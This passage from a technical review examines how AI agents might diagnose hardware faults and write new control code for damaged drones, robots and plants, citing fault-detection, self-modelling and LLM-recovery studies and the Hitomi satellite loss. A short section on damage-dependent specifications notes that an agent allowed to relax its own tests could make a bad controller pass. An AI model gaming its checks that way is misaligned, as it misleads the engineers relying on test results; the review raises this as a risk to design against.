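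Test movements don't help here, because the two equations agree for every possible command. Nor can they distinguish a sensor that reads half the true tilt from the loss of half the actuators. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) gives a general mathematical condition under which a system's outputs cannot isolate a fault in a particular actuator or sensor while the system is in a given state. Because more reasoning can't overcome such a limit, the agent needs new information, such as a reading from a second tilt sensor, a motor's speed or a camera's view of the horizon.

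Adding a sensor for every possible fault isn't practical. Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail* notes that an aircraft with nine rotors would need more than nine sensors, because a cracked rotor, a dead motor and a bad signal wire might each need their own. Extra sensors add cost and weight and can fail too. The Caltech group instead trained a neural network to detect a failure from the aircraft's behaviour in flight.

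### Test movements and their risks

Test movements can distinguish between explanations that predict different responses. Suppose two identical motors push the one-axis vehicle and always receive the same command. The residual can show that half the push is gone, but not which motor has stopped. Briefly commanding only one motor would show which one it is.

*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) describes a trade-off between passive and active fault identification. Passive identification relies on normal operation and often misses small faults, because ordinary commands may not move the vehicle enough to reveal them. Active identification adds test inputs, which expose faults sooner but can push the vehicle off course or past its safety limits. One compromise is to compute the smallest input that still guarantees detection, an approach that *Robust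 Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) traces to 2004 work by Campbell and Nikoukhah. *Fault Separation Based on An Excitation Operator* (2023) adds test signals to the command for each rotor of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and limits them so that the motors stay within their physical range and the drone can still follow its course.

A limit that is safe for a healthy vehicle may be unsafe for a damaged one. Suppose the one-axis vehicle has a deviation of 0.3 and the agent applies a test command of +0.3 for 0.2 seconds. Ignoring delays, the healthy vehicle reaches about 0.60, well within its recovery limit of 1. The damaged vehicle reaches about 0.52, just past its limit of 0.5, and no program can bring it back. A test command of -0.3 would have distinguished the two cases equally well while pushing the vehicle towards level. The agent should choose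 tests that would also be reasonable corrections, but it can't always do this if it doesn't know which way a damaged actuator pushes.

Damaged hardware may also get worse during diagnosis. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* argues for methods that need little data because a partly broken machine is more likely to degrade during a long adaptation.

Even a harmless test of a gait can mislead, because a gait that works briefly can deteriorate when the robot keeps using it, and each trial changes the position and speed from which the next one starts. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that tried gaits for 0.75 seconds at a time after losing the use of part or all of a leg. Kim's method combines these short trials with predictions of how each gait performs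 over a longer run. Across 108 simulated tasks, very poor final gaits were 27.8 percentage points less common than with a comparison method that lacked those predictions. However, the software was given the type and location of the damage, so the simulations don't show how well it would work with a wrong diagnosis.

### The right repair for the wrong vehicle

A wrong diagnosis can do more than waste time. The one-axis example has mostly ignored the delay between a measurement and the motors' response. With a total delay τ, the vehicle obeys

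dz/dt = 2z(t) - K·z(t - τ), where K = g·k

As before, K has to be above 2. Even then, the loop becomes unstable once the delay reaches

τ = arccos(2/K) / √(K² - 4)

This formula gives the limits mentioned earlier, 0.38 seconds for K = 3 and 0.22 seconds for K = 6. Suppose the actual delay is 0.3 seconds. The original gain is k = 1.5, and the repair for a vehicle that has lost half its actuators doubles it to k = 3.

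| Controller | Vehicle is healthy (g = 2) | Half the actuators have stopped (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, k = 1.5 | K = 3: stable | K = 1.5: unstable, tips over |
| Repaired, k = 3 | K = 6: unstable, swings ever wider | K = 3: stable |

The repair is correct for the damaged vehicle but destabilizes a healthy one. If a faulty sensor or a gust leads the agent to install it by mistake, the healthy vehicle begins to swing from side to side about every 1.4 seconds, and the swings double in size every 0.76 seconds. This is slightly faster than the untreated fault, which doubles the deviation every 0.83 seconds.

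Without the delay, a cautious engineer could have skipped the diagnosis and used k = 3 for both vehicles. But the delay means a single gain has to keep K between 2 and about 4.04 on both, so k must be between 2 and 2.02, which is too narrow a range to use.

With the rule k = 3/g, the estimate of g must still be less than 50% too high and, because of the delay, it must also be less than 26% too low. This is a generous tolerance for a measurement, but diagnosing the wrong part can easily cause a larger error.

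False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose a real fault occurs in one flight hour out of 1,000, and the detector always catches it but gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours. About ten of every eleven alarms would be false. An agent that installed k = 3 after each alarm would endanger about ten healthy vehicles for every one it saved.

Waiting for more evidence is also risky, because on the damaged vehicle a deviation of 0.05 grows to the physical limit of 0.5 in under three seconds. An agent cannot diagnose the fault that quickly, so the vehicle would need one of the hybrid schemes described earlier.

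### Warning signs that need no model of the vehicle

Residuals depend on a good model of the healthy vehicle. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (2026), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues detected growing instability in drones without using such a model. They relied on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances.

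With k = 1.5 and no delay, the one-axis vehicle takes about 0.7 seconds to halve a small deviation when healthy and 2.8 seconds after losing a quarter of its effectiveness. As recovery slows, each measurement becomes more like the one before it. Lag-1 autocorrelation measures this similarity by comparing a signal with itself one sample earlier. For samples half a second apart, it rises from 0.61 on the healthy vehicle to 0.88 after the same loss, and approaches 1 as the loss nears a third, where this controller stops working.

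The researchers measured the damage from the rotor speeds, which the drone's motor electronics already record. They cut 10% or 15% off one propeller's blades and recorded 247 flights of about a minute each, including some with undamaged propellers. The drone consistently lost control at around 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding manoeuvres. At 10%, it followed its course almost as well as when undamaged, so the damage was hard to detect from its path.

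The autocorrelation rose with the damage. In randomly chosen pairs of one damaged and one healthy flight, the damaged flight had the higher value 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% at 15%, compared with 50% by chance. The trend is clear across many flights, but a single reading at 10% damage is weak evidence, and in windy conditions the effect of such damage was hard to distinguish from that of the wind.

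Van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that the signal only detects instability. It doesn't identify the cause or show how close the vehicle is to the point of no return, and it needs a healthy reference flight. They calculated it after the flights and didn't use it to trigger a repair, but they suggest that it could one day guide reconfiguration in flight. It would be useful to an AI agent because it measures the stability of the vehicle and controller together, so it could also show that a new controller had made things worse.

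A companion paper, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), tested how early such a warning can come, using 91 real losses of control on four drones. In most of them, the drone spun rapidly and the motors' delay caused growing swings, much like those of the wrongly repaired one-axis vehicle. The method gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning, with an average of about 0.44 on the smallest drone. Half a second is enough for an autopilot to switch to a stored controller. On another drone, the method detected all 34 losses of control but also raised a false alarm in two of 11 normal flights. The study did not cover sudden catastrophic faults.

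### Robots that learn models of their own bodies

When damage changes a machine's shape, a few effectiveness numbers may not describe the damage, and the machine then needs a new model of its body. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, contrasts these robots with software agents that modify their own code. A humanoid robot must also keep its body model up to date, and it has to infer that model from its own sensors because it can't observe its body from outside.

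Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated this kind of diagnosis in 2006 with a four-legged robot. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models of its body that could explain the tilt. It then looked for the movement where the models' predictions differed most, performed it, and used the result to improve the models. After 16 movements, it used the best model to work out how to walk.

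When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the robot repeated the process and estimated the leg's remaining length with an average error of 2.2 centimetres. With randomly chosen movements, the error was 4.6 or 5.6 centimetres, depending on the procedure. After the damage, though, the software could change only the lengths of the limbs in its model, so it could properly represent a shortened leg but not a loose sensor or a jammed joint.

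Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover can't try hundreds of thousands of movements because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff." Choosing the movement for which the models' predictions differ most reduces the number of tests, but it doesn't by itself make each test safe.

*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) describes a six-legged robot that diagnosed damage while walking with its normal gait, without special test movements. One inexpensive motion sensor recorded how its body tilted. If the tilt varied by more than 5 degrees within half a second, and kept doing so for two seconds, the software reported damage. It then simulated robots with different leg segments missing and looked for the one whose motion best matched the recording. With three segments on each of six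 legs, there are 4,096 possible bodies, so the software used a search algorithm instead of trying them all.

The diagnostic method correctly identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests, taking about nine and a half minutes per test. It was right in all 14 tests with two damaged legs but in only two of the four with one. In the other two, it also identified a healthy leg as damaged because that leg moved in step with the broken one. It often got the number of missing segments wrong. The researchers also assumed that the sensor was working, which removes the hardest ambiguity. Ten minutes is acceptable for a robot that can stand still, but a drone would need a stable controller throughout the diagnosis.

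Newer self-models can adapt faster but may depend on information that a vehicle lacks during a mission. The soft robot wrist in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* relearned to estimate forces after cuts, burns and glue repairs, using 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. Models adapted to the wrist's actual condition had 49% less error on average than models fitted to a different condition. But a separate force sensor and a motion-tracking system provided the correct forces for this test. A vehicle on Mars or at sea would have to carry its own reliable source of reference measurements.

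Cameras can supply some of the missing information. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) built a model of an undamaged robot arm that predicted the position of the arm's tip with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model. They warn that a model can reproduce images well and still have the joints wrong, so they used separate position measurements to locate them. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blur, noise and cluttered backgrounds substantially worsen visual self-models and the recovery from damage that depends on them. Dust and vibration after an accident could cause the same problems.

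### What language models have done with a diagnosis

A language model could use a diagnosis written in ordinary words. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) describes software that predicts a damaged robot's motion from its recent movements and a text description of the damage. This approach would suit an agent that reads logs and writes reports, but a wrong description could lead to wrong predictions.

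In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested language models on fault recovery in two simulated industrial plants: a chemical reactor and a four-tank mixing unit. Conventional monitoring software detected and identified the fault. The language model received this diagnosis and a structured description of the plant's equipment, permitted operating states and limits. It chose a recovery path through those states, then the actions to carry it out. A simulator ran the plan, and a check based on fixed rules either accepted it or returned the reasons for rejecting it. If the model's plans kept failing, a safety system took over.

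The language model could only switch pumps and valves on or off in the mixing unit and set new targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow in the reactor. The reactor's ordinary controllers kept running with their existing code and gains, so changing their targets was milder than retuning them.

The researchers tested two small OpenAI models, with ten runs for each fault:

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
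|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit | Clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit | Sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Fouling, which reduces cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Coolant valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

In the sensor-fault runs, GPT-4o-mini often sent liquid through a bypass although the normal route still worked. The step that chose pumps and valves then correctly carried out the mistaken plan. Feedback from the failed attempts fixed only a third of the runs that needed it. With the weakened pump, the model chose a suitable recovery state but then switched on the main pump, apparently because it reconsidered the fault.

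Both models are far weaker than those available in late 2026, so these failure rates are probably out of date. A run took 33 to 52 seconds on average, which suits slow industrial processes but not a drone.

The more lasting limitation is that the design relies on the monitoring software to locate the fault. Vyas and colleagues chose this because locating a fault requires combining more evidence and more open-ended reasoning. They note that a model without this information may keep proposing plausible actions that don't apply. Kumar's robot-arm agent similarly made six misdirected revisions before finding a sign error in its vision code.

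The simulator was also limited to testing plans against faults that engineers had modelled beforehand. After an unfamiliar fault, an agent on the vehicle would have to add its own diagnosis to the simulator before testing a repair. If that diagnosis were wrong, the simulation would contain the same error, and a repair that worked there could still fail on the real vehicle.

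## Writing new control code and the limits of doing so

Even with a correct diagnosis, an agent often needs several attempts to write a working controller, so it works in a loop. It gathers evidence about what the vehicle did, diagnoses the fault, writes code, tests it, and uses the results as evidence for the next version.

Take the earlier case of the one-axis vehicle that has lost all its actuators but can still swing its cargo arm. With an arm command a between -1 and 1, the vehicle obeys

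dz/dt = 2z + 0.4·a

The telemetry shows that the tilt no longer responds to u, so the agent concludes that the actuators have failed and writes a routine for the arm. The rule a = -7.5z would work, because it gives dz/dt = (2 - 3)·z = -z. If the agent leaves out the minus sign, the deviation grows at a rate of 5z, which is obvious after one run in a simulator. On the real vehicle, a tilt of 0.05 would pass 0.2, the largest the arm can correct, in about 0.3 seconds, and the agent would have to fix the rule before then to save the vehicle.

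### Rewriting a robot arm's controller between trials

Kumar's simulated robot arm, described earlier, shows the whole loop. The arm had one camera, which recorded colour and depth. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. After each trial it received images, the shortest distance between gripper and object, and a log of the arm's phases, such as reaching, descending and grasping. Before writing code, it had to name the main failure, decide whether the cause lay in the vision code, the control logic or the settings, and choose the most useful change. Its instructions were to keep the overall structure of the previous controller.

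Two of the three tasks went quickly. Lifting a cube took three calls to the language model. In the first trial, the arm stalled because the vision code's estimate of the cube's depth was off by 2.5 centimetres. In the second, it pressed down while closing the gripper and lost the cube. The third trial succeeded, as did four repeats with the cube in random positions. The second task was dropping a drinks can into a bin. The first program searched for a silver can, but the can appeared red in the camera image, and the next program failed to distinguish it from a red marker in the bin. After two rewrites, the arm succeeded in all 20 repeats.

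The third task, the cube-stacking described earlier, allowed an error of about 2 centimetres. Versions 0 to 6 scored 0% because the faulty vision code misplaced the cubes by 5 to 8 centimetres. Version 10, with that code corrected, succeeded 70% of the time. Later versions retried failed grasps and stopped updating the lower cube's position just before placing the upper one, and version 20 reached 91%.

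In the remaining failures, the gripper's fingers bumped the lower cube as the arm came down. The agent correctly identified the cause from the images but never found a way to place the cube without this contact, although Kumar thinks one probably exists.

Kumar also gave the three tasks to a second agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3, which solved none of them within the same number of attempts. The comparison shows that the loop's performance depends on the model it uses, but it is a poor guide to which agent is better today because much newer models are now available.

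Unlike Kumar's arm, a vehicle in service does not get a fresh scene for each attempt. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) describes an agent that writes and runs programs in one continuous session. Editing the code does not undo what the robot has already done, so each new program has to start from the scene the last one left. The one-axis vehicle would likewise start with whatever tilt the last version caused.

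Evidence can also be scarcer on a vehicle than on a fixed arm. *Fly-by-Code* (2026), which applies coding agents to drones that handle objects, notes that a camera mounted on the drone often faces the wrong way when the task ends. Even a good final image may not show whether a grip failed because of the angle of contact or because the drone could not make the required movement. The agent therefore writes a second program that runs in simulation to gather the missing evidence, then decides whether to revise the first program.

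### Writing code against a test suite

An agent can also check its code with a fixed set of automated tests instead of one trial at a time. The system in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, from March 2026, does this for a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting stationary obstacles. Some tests check the code itself, for example to see whether it uses forbidden libraries. Others check individual functions, and the last group runs the whole journey. When a controller written by one language model fails, a second model first edits the code directly. If that doesn't help, the second model adds rules to the first model's instructions, and the first model writes a new controller.

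The researchers gave each of five models five runs of up to 20 rounds. On a flat map, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a passing controller on the first attempt in three runs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in two each, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in none. With revision, every model passed in all five runs. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 needed at most five rounds, and GPT-4o needed up to 15. In a three-dimensional simulator, every model passed within nine rounds.

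Progress can be uneven. In one GPT-5.2 run, the robot started about 222 pixels from the goal, and the first controller brought it within 103 pixels. After a direct edit, it got no closer than 200. The second model then added rules to the instructions, including one that made the robot turn for a while if it stopped making progress. With the controller written from those rules, the robot reached the goal, and one more edit removed a forbidden library.

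These results are good evidence that revising code works better than writing it in a single attempt, though five runs per model is a small sample. The robot had no hardware faults and the obstacles never moved. Passing the test showed only that a controller could complete one particular journey.

### Changing a drone's settings in flight

A language model can also retune a vehicle's control parameters, the mildest kind of change, while the vehicle is moving. Han, Yu and colleagues tested this in *RisConFix* (2025) on a simulated drone running ArduPilot, using 1,421 sets of parameters that were likely to cause unstable flight. A monitoring program checked whether the drone strayed more than 10 metres from its planned path, lost thrust, got stuck or crashed. When it detected one of these problems, a language model proposed new parameter values, and the system loaded them into the autopilot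 during the flight. If the problem continued, the model could try again, up to five times.

With a DeepSeek model, the system repaired 1,380 of the 1,421 configurations (97%), 1,148 of them on the first attempt. With a Qwen model, it repaired 1,171 (82%) and took 2.9 attempts on average, compared with 1.2 for DeepSeek. With each model, another 39 configurations completed the mission without triggering a repair, so not every configuration in the set was harmful in these flights.

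These were bad settings on a drone with undamaged hardware. The model received only a label for the type of trouble, the current parameters, and the developers' recommended range and step size for each one, without any flight data. This worked because good settings exist for an undamaged drone and the recommended ranges help locate them. Restoring the default settings might have repaired many of the same cases, but Han and colleagues did not compare their system with that approach. They also measured efficiency in repair attempts, which does not show how long a repair takes.

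After a hardware fault, the recommended ranges may exclude the values that work. In the earlier example with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the gains that suit the healthy vehicle and those that suit the damaged one overlap only between 2 and 2.02. A model that followed a manual written for the healthy vehicle would have almost no working values to choose from. Given only the label "straying from the path", it also could not detect that the manual no longer applied.

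### A swarm that requests new code

In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) let robots replace part of their program during a mission. The robots had to move forward in a square formation but started with no code for avoiding obstacles. One robot acted as a temporary leader and collected sensor data from the others. If the leader stopped making progress for long enough, it sent a description of the swarm and its surroundings to DeepSeek R1, a language model on a remote server, with a general request to find the problem and improve the code. The leader then installed the new code and passed it to the rest of the swarm.

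In 20 simulated trials with 15 obstacles, a swarm of 25 ground robots and nine flying robots completed its mission 17 times (85%). The researchers also demonstrated the method once with six real robots and two obstacles.

All three failures occurred because the new code left out the leader's check for stuck robots, so some robots stayed behind while the rest finished. That check was in the part of the program that the model was free to rewrite. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code that can change and code that cannot. This separation matters more for a damaged vehicle, because a rewrite might remove the function that triggers a return to safety.

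An obstacle is also easier to handle than a broken motor. A ground robot that gets stuck can wait for the server's reply, and its wheels and sensors still behave as the model predicts.

### Redesigning a controller when performance drops

*AURORA* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) is the experiment closest in design to fault-tolerant control. Its language-model agents build a simplified mathematical model of a system and write a controller based on it. While the controller runs, a lightweight monitor checks for worsening performance and attributes it to one of three causes: the model has the wrong structure, its parameters have drifted, or the model is accurate but the controller is inadequate. An agent then redesigns the part at fault while the old controller keeps running.

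When the researchers injected faults into five simulated systems, the monitor chose the right group 91% of the time. Across eight benchmark systems, tracking was 6% to 12% better than with controllers tuned by experts and 4% to 5% better than with classical adaptive methods. The improvement over adaptive methods is modest for such a complicated system, which suggests that adaptive control already captures most of the benefit when a few numbers can describe how the plant has changed. Keeping the old controller in service also depends on it working well enough until a replacement is ready, which is not true of the unsuitable controller on the damaged one-axis vehicle.

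### What has happened on real machines

A full test of the idea would need a real vehicle with a physically broken part, and an agent that writes low-level control code and deploys it before the mission ends. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, but one may exist, because the search did not cover news reports or company announcements and was not aimed specifically at spacecraft or legged robots. Several experiments meet some of these requirements.

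The nearest match is a robot arm with a single joint. In *LITHE*, Lim and Clites (2026) ran the arm's controller 1,000 times a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. A language model on a separate workstation wrote two short test programs to measure how gravity pulled on the arm and its unknown load, then wrote a new control law in C++ that compensated for gravity. Each program took about 2.5 seconds to compile, and the Raspberry Pi then swapped it in without missing a control cycle.

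The typical tracking error fell from 71.7 degrees to 43.0 just after the swap, and later to 18.9. The first figure is high because the researchers deliberately started with a badly tuned controller. When they froze the computer's high-level software for 1.5 seconds, the new control law held the load. But no part of the arm was broken, and an arm fixed in place can't fall as an aircraft can. Lim and Clites say the stability of machine-written controllers is an open problem, and they recommend hardware limits on torque and speed.

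Language models have influenced the control of real drones, but with less freedom than writing new code would allow. In *REAL*, Tagliabue, Kondo and colleagues (2023) gave a drone's controller a value for the drone's mass that was about 15% wrong. GPT-4 received short error reports over Wi-Fi and replied every one to ten seconds with commands from a fixed list, such as "increase thrust". These commands brought the altitude error within 30 centimetres, or within 10 centimetres when the list also included options for retuning the controller. In another flight, the researchers fixed a 210-gram weight to one of the drone's arms, and the model gradually reduced the resulting position errors. They limited the model to a fixed list because they considered running generated code potentially dangerous.

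The strongest result with a weakened motor involved no language model. In *RAYA* (2026), researchers cut the command to one motor of a very small quadrotor by 40% and flew it in the airflow of two fans. They gave the controller no information about either change. The controller, which included a learned estimate of which states the drone could recover from, completed all five flights but touched the floor once, while none of the three comparison controllers completed any. The whole program ran 20 times a second on the drone's own microcontroller. An agent that writes new code after a partial motor loss would have to outperform this controller to justify the extra risk.

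| Experiment | Machine | Problem | What changed during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Clites | Real one-joint arm | Poor tuning, unknown load | Low-level control code |
| Tagliabue and colleagues | Real drone | Wrong mass setting, added weight | Preset corrections and controller tuning |
| *RAYA* | Real drone | One motor weakened by software | Commands from a fixed program |
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated swarm, one real demonstration | Obstacles | Movement code |
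| Han and colleagues | Simulated drone | Bad settings | Parameters |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated benchmark systems | Injected faults | Plant model and controller code |

Other work shows the parts of this approach working separately on real hardware. In *WetRobo* (2026), a coding agent revised its own programs on laboratory robots until it succeeded at three basic tasks. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 a language model commanded real quadcopters running ArduPilot and PX4. The model sent flight commands and the autopilots carried them out, while a human pilot stood ready to take over.

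### Lost power stays lost

Some obstacles will remain no matter how good the models become. The first is the physical limit described earlier. Once the one-axis vehicle's deviation exceeds g/2, no program can bring it back with the actuators that g describes. The cargo arm helps only because it is an additional actuator.

New code can still let a damaged vehicle operate with reduced capability. A quadrotor uses its four motors to control four quantities: total thrust and rotation about three axes. With three motors, it can no longer control all four independently, and the choice of which to give up depends on the mission as much as on control. For example, a new controller can leave the heading uncontrolled, let the drone spin, and use the remaining motors to keep it level on average and bring it down gently.

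The same problem arises in industrial plants. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues describe a temperature target that is within its permitted range but that no controller can reach, because the cooling system is already running at full power. A sensible recovery is to reduce the flow through the plant so that it needs less cooling. They suggest using language models to choose between such options and conventional controllers to do the rest.

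### Specifications written for a healthy vehicle

An agent writes code to satisfy a specification. Engineers usually write that specification for a working vehicle, so it can be too strict after damage. For example, a quadrotor with only three working motors cannot pass a test that requires a steady heading. The wheeled robot in the test-driven experiments had to reach its goal within 2,500 simulation steps. If its motors had lost half their speed, a controller could have steered perfectly and still run out of time, and the agent would have started rewriting a good program because it failed the test.

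A specification can also be too loose. Suppose a rule requires the one-axis vehicle's deviation to stay below 0.8. This leaves some margin when the vehicle is healthy, because it can recover from any deviation below 1. After half the actuators stop, it can recover only from deviations below 0.5. The rule would still allow a controller to let the deviation reach 0.6, and the vehicle would be lost.

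The agent therefore needs permission to change some of the requirements, but an agent that can relax its own tests can also make a bad controller pass. Engineers could instead decide in advance how the requirements depend on the damage. For the one-axis vehicle, the rule could be that the deviation must stay below 0.4·g, which is 0.8 when the vehicle is healthy and 0.4 after the fault. A wrong diagnosis would still produce a wrong estimate of g, and therefore a wrong limit. The rule also covers only damage that the formula can express, and other faults are the main reason for wanting new code.

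### New code has to fit into old code

A new controller also has to work with the rest of the autopilot, which even experienced developers find difficult. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) found 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two mature and widely used autopilots. One language-model agent read the code and proposed possible flaws, another wrote tests and ran them in a simulator, and a third checked the flight logs. Two human experts reviewed the 147 flaws the system reported and rejected 40. Merging two pairs of duplicates left 105.

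More than half of the flaws, 57, were in how the software handled commands, for example by accepting impossible values. Another 29 arose because different parts of the software held inconsistent information. In one, an operator tells a drone running PX4 to pause, and one part of the program records the pause, but the navigation code may keep using the old target. The drone then flies on towards its next waypoint while the operator sees the new mode displayed.

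Another flaw can trap a drone between two no-fly zones. When a drone breaches a zone, PX4 moves it back out. Each such move is reasonable on its own, but in a narrow corridor it can push the drone into the zone behind. PX4 then moves the drone in the opposite direction, and the drone may go back and forth until someone takes over.

An agent that replaces a controller could easily make it inconsistent with the vehicle's other code. For example, it might write a good controller for a drone with weak motors while the navigation code continued to plan turns for a healthy drone. Testing the new controller on its own would not reveal the mismatch.

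Liang and colleagues examined command and mission logic and left out low-level controllers, so their study is not evidence that the fast control loops in these autopilots are unreliable. It does show that a model's ability to find flaws depends heavily on being given the right part of the code. PX4 and ArduPilot contain more than six million lines. In a small preliminary test with one known flaw, GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts when the researchers supplied the relevant extracts. When given the complete source files for that part of the program, GPT-5.4 and three other models all missed it. The researchers solved this by building a searchable map of the code's connections beforehand, and engineers could prepare a similar map for an onboard agent before launch.

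### Timing, memory and numerical errors

A controller with the right formula can still fail if its code runs too slowly. In an autopilot loop that runs 400 times a second, every pass must finish within 2.5 milliseconds. Some methods, which repeat a calculation until the answer is good enough, may take 1 millisecond in ordinary flight but 10 when the vehicle is in an unusual state, which is likely just after damage. Lim and Clites warn that a complex or inefficient control law could overrun their arm's 1-millisecond limit.

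Memory errors can take longer to appear. If a new controller stores ten 8-byte measurements on every pass, runs 400 passes a second and never deletes the measurements, it uses another 32 kilobytes of memory every second. It would fill a small flight computer's 192 kilobytes in six seconds, even if nothing else were using the memory, but it would still pass a five-second test.

Numerical errors often come from cases that the programmer did not consider. The diagnosis described earlier estimates the one-axis vehicle's effectiveness as g = 2 + residual/u. When u is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the residual changes the estimate by 10. When the residual and u are both zero, the division gives NaN ("not a number") on many computers. The gain, k = 3/g, is then also NaN, and so is the command.

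A safety clamp may not catch a NaN command. A common clamp checks whether the command is above 1, then whether it is below -1, and corrects it in either case. Both checks are false for NaN, so the value passes unchanged to the motors. Human programmers make similar mistakes. Liang and colleagues found command handlers that accepted NaN as the radius of a flight boundary. They also found that ArduPilot accepts a negative number of repetitions for a servo movement and can interpret it as a very large one, which keeps the servo moving almost endlessly.

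Language models can write code that avoids these hazards, and compilers and automated tools catch some of the errors that remain. But an agent repairing a vehicle in service has little time to look for errors that appear only after a minute of running, or only when two measurements are both zero.

### Onboard computing and lost links

In most of the experiments, the language model did not run on the robot. The swarm used an internet service, the drone with the wrong mass setting used Wi-Fi, and the one-joint arm used a workstation with its own graphics card. Vyas and colleagues note that remote models are the most capable but add network delay and make recovery depend on an outside provider. This is acceptable in a plant that has tens of seconds for each decision. A vehicle may lose the connection altogether, and the accident that breaks a motor can also break the antenna or the power supply.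 Even with a working radio, a signal from near Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Earth.

Smaller models fit on board more easily but write worse programs. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a way to narrow this gap in quality in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*. A large model writes a library of robot skills in advance, and the system tests them on a standard robot arm. A catalogue records which parts of each program depend on the hardware. When the program has to run on a different arm or gripper, a small model with 7 billion parameters rewrites only those parts, and it can make further corrections while the program runs.

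In simulation, this method completed 73% of tasks after a change of arm and 82.5% after a change of gripper. The same small model completed only 17% and 22% when it wrote programs from scratch, and a much larger OpenAI model completed 67.5% and 75%. In a separate comparison, when the researchers replaced the small corrections made during operation with complete rewrites, the robot's average idle time rose from about 2 seconds to 91 and the success rate fell from 83% to 27%.

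This suggests that an onboard agent in a damaged vehicle should edit prepared code wherever it can. But the small model ran on a desktop graphics card, which is too large and uses too much power for most small drones. The method also relied on an accurate description of the new hardware. A manual can provide this for a different gripper, but if the gripper is bent, the robot has to rely on its own diagnosis.

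### The gap between simulator and vehicle

An agent that tests code in a simulator tends to produce code that suits the simulator. Suppose half of the one-axis vehicle's actuators have stopped, and the agent is looking for the gain k that levels the vehicle fastest. Its simulator leaves out the delay between measurement and response. In the simulator, the deviation shrinks at a rate of 1 per second with k = 3 and 4 per second with k = 6, so the agent chooses k = 6. On the real vehicle, which has a delay of 0.3 seconds, k = 3 works, but k = 6 causes the same growing swings as the mistaken repair described earlier.

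The agent chose the worse controller because high gains scored better in the simulator, which left out the delay that makes them dangerous. Its diagnosis was correct and it made no programming error. More search would have led to an even worse choice, since even higher gains score better in that simulator. Adding the delay to the simulator fixes this example, but a real vehicle also has sensor noise, flexible parts and motors that heat up, and it's hard to know in advance which omission will matter.

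Kumar acknowledges that real robots would add noise and imprecise movement that his simulated arm did not have. Liang and colleagues had to set aside 235 of the 428 possible flaws their system proposed, because checking them required particular hardware, such as a camera mount, winch or gripper. In the simulator they could see that the autopilot had accepted a command, but not what the device would have done. The one-axis vehicle's cargo arm would present the same problem. Nobody expected to use the arm for balance, so the vehicle's simulator probably does not model how swinging it shifts the vehicle's weight.

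## Verification before deployment

Verification checks that code meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification fits the real vehicle. For example, the controller u = -3z meets the earlier specification for the healthy one-axis vehicle, which allows deviations up to 0.8. After half the actuators stop, the code still meets that specification, but the specification no longer fits the vehicle.

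An AI agent can verify its code with a computer and enough time. Validation also requires evidence about the damaged hardware, and that evidence may be scarce.

### The loss of Hitomi

Hitomi, an X-ray satellite operated by the Japanese space agency JAXA, broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The accident involved errors in both validation and verification. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs it from telemetry and simulations.

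The Hitomi satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which have a small constant error. Its software estimated that error using star trackers, cameras that work out the satellite's orientation from the stars, and subtracted it. After each turn towards a new target, the estimate jumped briefly until star tracker readings brought it back down. On 26 March the star tracker stopped tracking before its readings could correct the estimate, which stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was pointing steadily at its target, but the software calculated that it was rotating and used the reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a satellite) to counter that rotation, which made the satellite start rotating.

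When the star tracker recovered, its correct reading differed from the software's estimate by more than 1 degree, so the software rejected it. The designers had specified this rule to filter out sporadic noise. They had also left the Sun sensor out of the check for wrong orientation, because its accurate field of view was narrower than the satellite's normal range of angles. The software therefore followed its specification for about six hours while the satellite slowly turned its solar panels away from the Sun.

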